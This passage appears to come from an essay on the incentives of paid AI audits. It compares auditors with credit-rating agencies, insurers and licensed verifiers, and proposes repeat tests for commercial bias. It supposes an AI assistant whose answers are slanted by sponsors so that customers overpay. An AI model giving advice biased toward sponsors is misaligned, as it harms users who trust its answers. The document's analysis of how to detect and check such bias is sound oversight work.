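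Insurance would probably work poorly for biased advice as well, because few customers would discover that they had overpaid by $20, and fewer still would sue over it. An insurer that expected no claims would have no reason to look for the bias, unless customers could sue as a group or regulators imposed large fines.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may become rubber stamps. It considers having insurers, business users or a pooled fund pay the auditors instead, but finds little evidence about how well these alternatives work and leaves open which would suit AI best.

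### How far the comparison with ratings goes

Critics of paid AI audits usually cite mortgage ratings, but issuers also paid for corporate ratings, which held up much better. The Progressive Policy Institute, which defends the issuer-pays model, asks whether that model might offer lessons for the safety certification of new products. Corporate ratings are a fair objection to the claim that payment by the assessed company always ruins an assessment. But they are not very reassuring about AI audits, because an AI auditor would have far fewer clients than an agency that rates corporate bonds.

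AI auditors could also acquire a regulatory licence. Connecticut is starting a trial in which companies can obtain certificates from approved private verifiers. Weil says a certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Companies would then have a reason to buy certificates even if nobody trusted the certificates.

The comparison is less discouraging for audits of advice than for audits of catastrophic risk. A dangerous system may never cause a catastrophe, so an auditor who carelessly approves it could keep a perfect record for years. But commercial bias shows up in everyday answers. If one auditor reported that sponsors had no effect on an assistant, a second auditor with the same access could check by repeating the 4,000 questions. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators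 could veto.
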